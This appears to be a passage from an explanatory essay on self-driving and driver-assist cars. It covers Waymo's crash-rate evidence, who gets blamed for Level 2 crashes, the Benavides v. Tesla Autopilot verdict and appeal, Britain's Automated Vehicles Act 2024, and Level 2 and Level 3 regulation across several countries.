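The evidence for removing the supervisor comes mostly from Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel and compares the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in 11 groups of crash types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results as 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians. There were also 96 percent fewer crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

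The study passed peer review, but Waymo employs its authors, and human benchmarks depend on estimates of unreported minor crashes. Insurance claims provide a partial check because they come from a different source. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 percent lower than for people driving the newest cars with modern safety features. Newer cars therefore don't fully explain Waymo's advantage.

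Waymo has since published figures for more than 220 million miles, up to March 2026. According to EVwire, its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, or 45 fewer. That implies about 48 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. Chance could easily have changed the count of 3 by one or two, but not by enough to erase the difference.

The figures are weaker evidence about deaths alone. Crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so human drivers might cause two or three deaths over this distance. Waymo would need to drive many more miles to show a lower death rate.

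These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars can operate without a supervisor in the cities it has chosen. They don't show that having no supervisor made the cars safer, because Waymo's cars also differ from Level 2 cars in their sensors, maps and service areas. Another company could not claim the same safety record just by removing the driver.

There is no comparable evidence for Level 3 cars because they have not driven enough miles. Few people have bought them, and their automation works on few roads.

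### Who should answer for a predictable failure?

Manufacturers' terms generally make the Level 2 driver responsible for watching the road. The public largely agrees, according to Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They gave 250 people a description of a crash. In each version, the car had driven well for a long time, then suddenly asked the driver to take over, and the driver failed to.

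The descriptions differed in what the driver had been doing. One driver had been paying full attention. Others had chosen to look for a podcast or read the news, or had drifted into thoughts about dinner or a holiday. Each participant read one description and rated on a 100-point scale how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

People held the driver far more responsible than anyone else, by about 56 points over the manufacturer and 65 over the car. They recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but they did not blame the manufacturer any more when the driver was distracted. They also blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to read.

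Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because responsibility should match a person's ability to control the outcome. But we can reasonably blame a driver who chose to read the news, just as we blame a drunk driver who cannot steer, because both could have avoided becoming unable to control the car. This reasoning doesn't apply to a driver who was trying to watch and started thinking about dinner, because people drift off without deciding to, and the car's design makes it more likely.

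The experiment measured opinions about imaginary crashes, and a court would hear far more evidence. Public opinion still matters because jurors and legislators share it.

One way to assign liability, developed by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi in 1970, is to blame whoever could have prevented the crash most cheaply. A driver can put the phone away at no cost, which favours blaming the driver. But a manufacturer can see from data across its fleet that some drivers won't, and can change the warnings in every car with one update. If thousands of drivers make the same mistake, punishing them one at a time is unlikely to stop the rest. A court can also hold both the driver and the manufacturer liable.

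### The Benavides verdict

An American jury did this in August 2025, in a case about a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

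The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the harm and McGee responsible for the rest. According to Insurance Journal (2026), it was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis when the jury considered the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on Tesla's own conduct, so the driver's larger share of the blame does not by itself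 rule them out.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have supported Tesla. They say excessive damages deter useful innovation, and that the punitive award should be at most three times the compensation, or about $128 million. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products, as Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*.

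The victims' side told the appeal court that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). If so, his inattention came partly from an expectation that Tesla had created. As of 9 November 2026, the court had not ruled on Tesla's request to set the verdict aside, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

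### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible for a crash before it happens, rather than leave the question to a jury afterwards. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car needs that supervision, so it cannot qualify, and its driver remains responsible for the driving.

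If an authorised car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", has not committed the offence. The company behind the car must answer to the regulator instead. The user-in-charge still has duties such as insuring the car, and becomes responsible for the driving again after the car has asked them to take over and given them enough time to do so.

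The Act also restricts marketing that could lead people to believe a car drives itself when it is not authorised to do so. This addresses mistaken expectations before the buyer gets into the car.

With such a sharp line, drivers can know whether they have to watch. But the problems of Level 2 remain largely unchanged, because a driver who fails at the unsuitable job of supervising is still the one who breaks the law. Much of the Act also depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it expected to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

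### Level 2 and Level 3 on the market

Carmakers have mostly chosen to sell Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise. Cicchino reports that in 2023 more than half of new model lines in the United States offered Level 2 as standard or as an option. American manufacturers certify their own cars, so they need no federal approval before selling Level 2 or Level 3 systems. However, the federal regulator can order a recall, and states can set conditions for use.

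Europe requires approval before sale. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, requires cars with Level 2 systems to check that the driver stays engaged. Regulation No. 157 has allowed Level 3 systems since 2021, at first up to 60 km/h and, since 2023, up to 130 km/h.

Few companies have used that permission. Mercedes began selling its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022, and Nevada and California allowed it in 2023. BMW followed in Germany in 2024 with a system for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. In January 2026, the press reported that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because demand was modest and the system was expensive to produce.

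China has many Level 2 cars, and in April 2025 its industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what these cars could do. In December 2025 the ministry approved the first two Level 3 models, from Changan and Arcfox, for trials on specified roads. One could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing.
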